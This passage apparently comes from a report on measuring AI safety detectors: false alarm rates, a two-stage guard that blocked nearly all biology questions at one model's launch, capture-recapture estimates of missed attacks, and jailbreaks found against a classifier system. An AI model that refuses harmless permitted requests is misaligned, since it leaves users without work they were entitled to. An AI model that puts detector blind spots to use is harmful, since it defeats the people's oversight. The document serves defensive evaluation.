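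The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the system caught, so it is slightly higher than the false positive rate. It is still far below the rates of most laboratory detectors. For example, the characters-per-token filter of Zychlinski and Kainan wrongly flagged an estimated 0.8% of ordinary prompts with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which is 16 times as high. MTK, the detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, had a target false positive rate of 5%, which is 100 times as high.

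These comparisons are rough. Anthropic's system looks for content about a few kinds of weapon, which most conversations never mention, while a disguise detector has to handle odd-looking text on any subject. Zychlinski and Kainan also used public collections of prompts rather than one service's traffic. Even a test on real conversations can give a different rate from deployment. Cunningham and colleagues set the whole-exchange guard to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it flagged 0.038% of Claude's traffic.

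A disguise detector wouldn't need to match the 0.05% refusal rate if it only chose messages for a closer check. The first stage of Anthropic's final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refused about 1 in 110 of those cases. A disguise detector would add a modest 0.8% to the 5.5% if the laboratory estimate held on real traffic.

### False alarms concentrated in one field

Guards that rarely intervene on average can still intervene often for some users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guards that passed some requests to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions had no such handoffs. But at launch Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

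In independent tests, the effect varied widely between benchmarks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the testing company Vals AI let an older Claude model answer whatever Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures instead lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%. The guards must therefore have intercepted at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

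In August, Anthropic announced a retrained guard that reduced such diversions in biology by about 85%. The company later chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's guards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

A disguise detector's false alarms would probably also fall mostly on certain groups, such as programmers who paste encoded data or people who write in Persian. An operator who looked only at the average false alarm rate might not notice. Similarly, a scanner that reacts to packing can work well for most users and still block one company's legitimate software.

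### Estimating what nobody caught

Operators' logs contain every message, but their published counts include only the attacks that someone recognised. Two detectors together can give a rough idea of how many they missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

total ≈ A × B / C

The overlap between two detectors' findings can be used to estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose one detector finds 100 attacks and another finds 80, and 40 of these are the same. The second detector found 40% of the first one's attacks, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all attacks, which would make the total about 200. Together the detectors found 140, so they probably missed about 60.

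The formula assumes the detectors make independent errors. A well-reworded request may escape both, which makes the estimate too low. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for the web surveys, because they all began by searching for known phrases.

Microsoft's case comes closer to an independent test of the other layers, because the tag-character signature picked out messages without relying on their verdicts. Those layers caught over 99% of the messages. But the result covers only one bulk campaign with easily recognised senders, so it doesn't show how well the same layers would catch a single, carefully written email.

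Paid attackers offer another check, because the operator knows how many attempts they made and which succeeded. The result still depends on who takes part. For the two-stage version of Anthropic's system, participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that made it answer all the questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.
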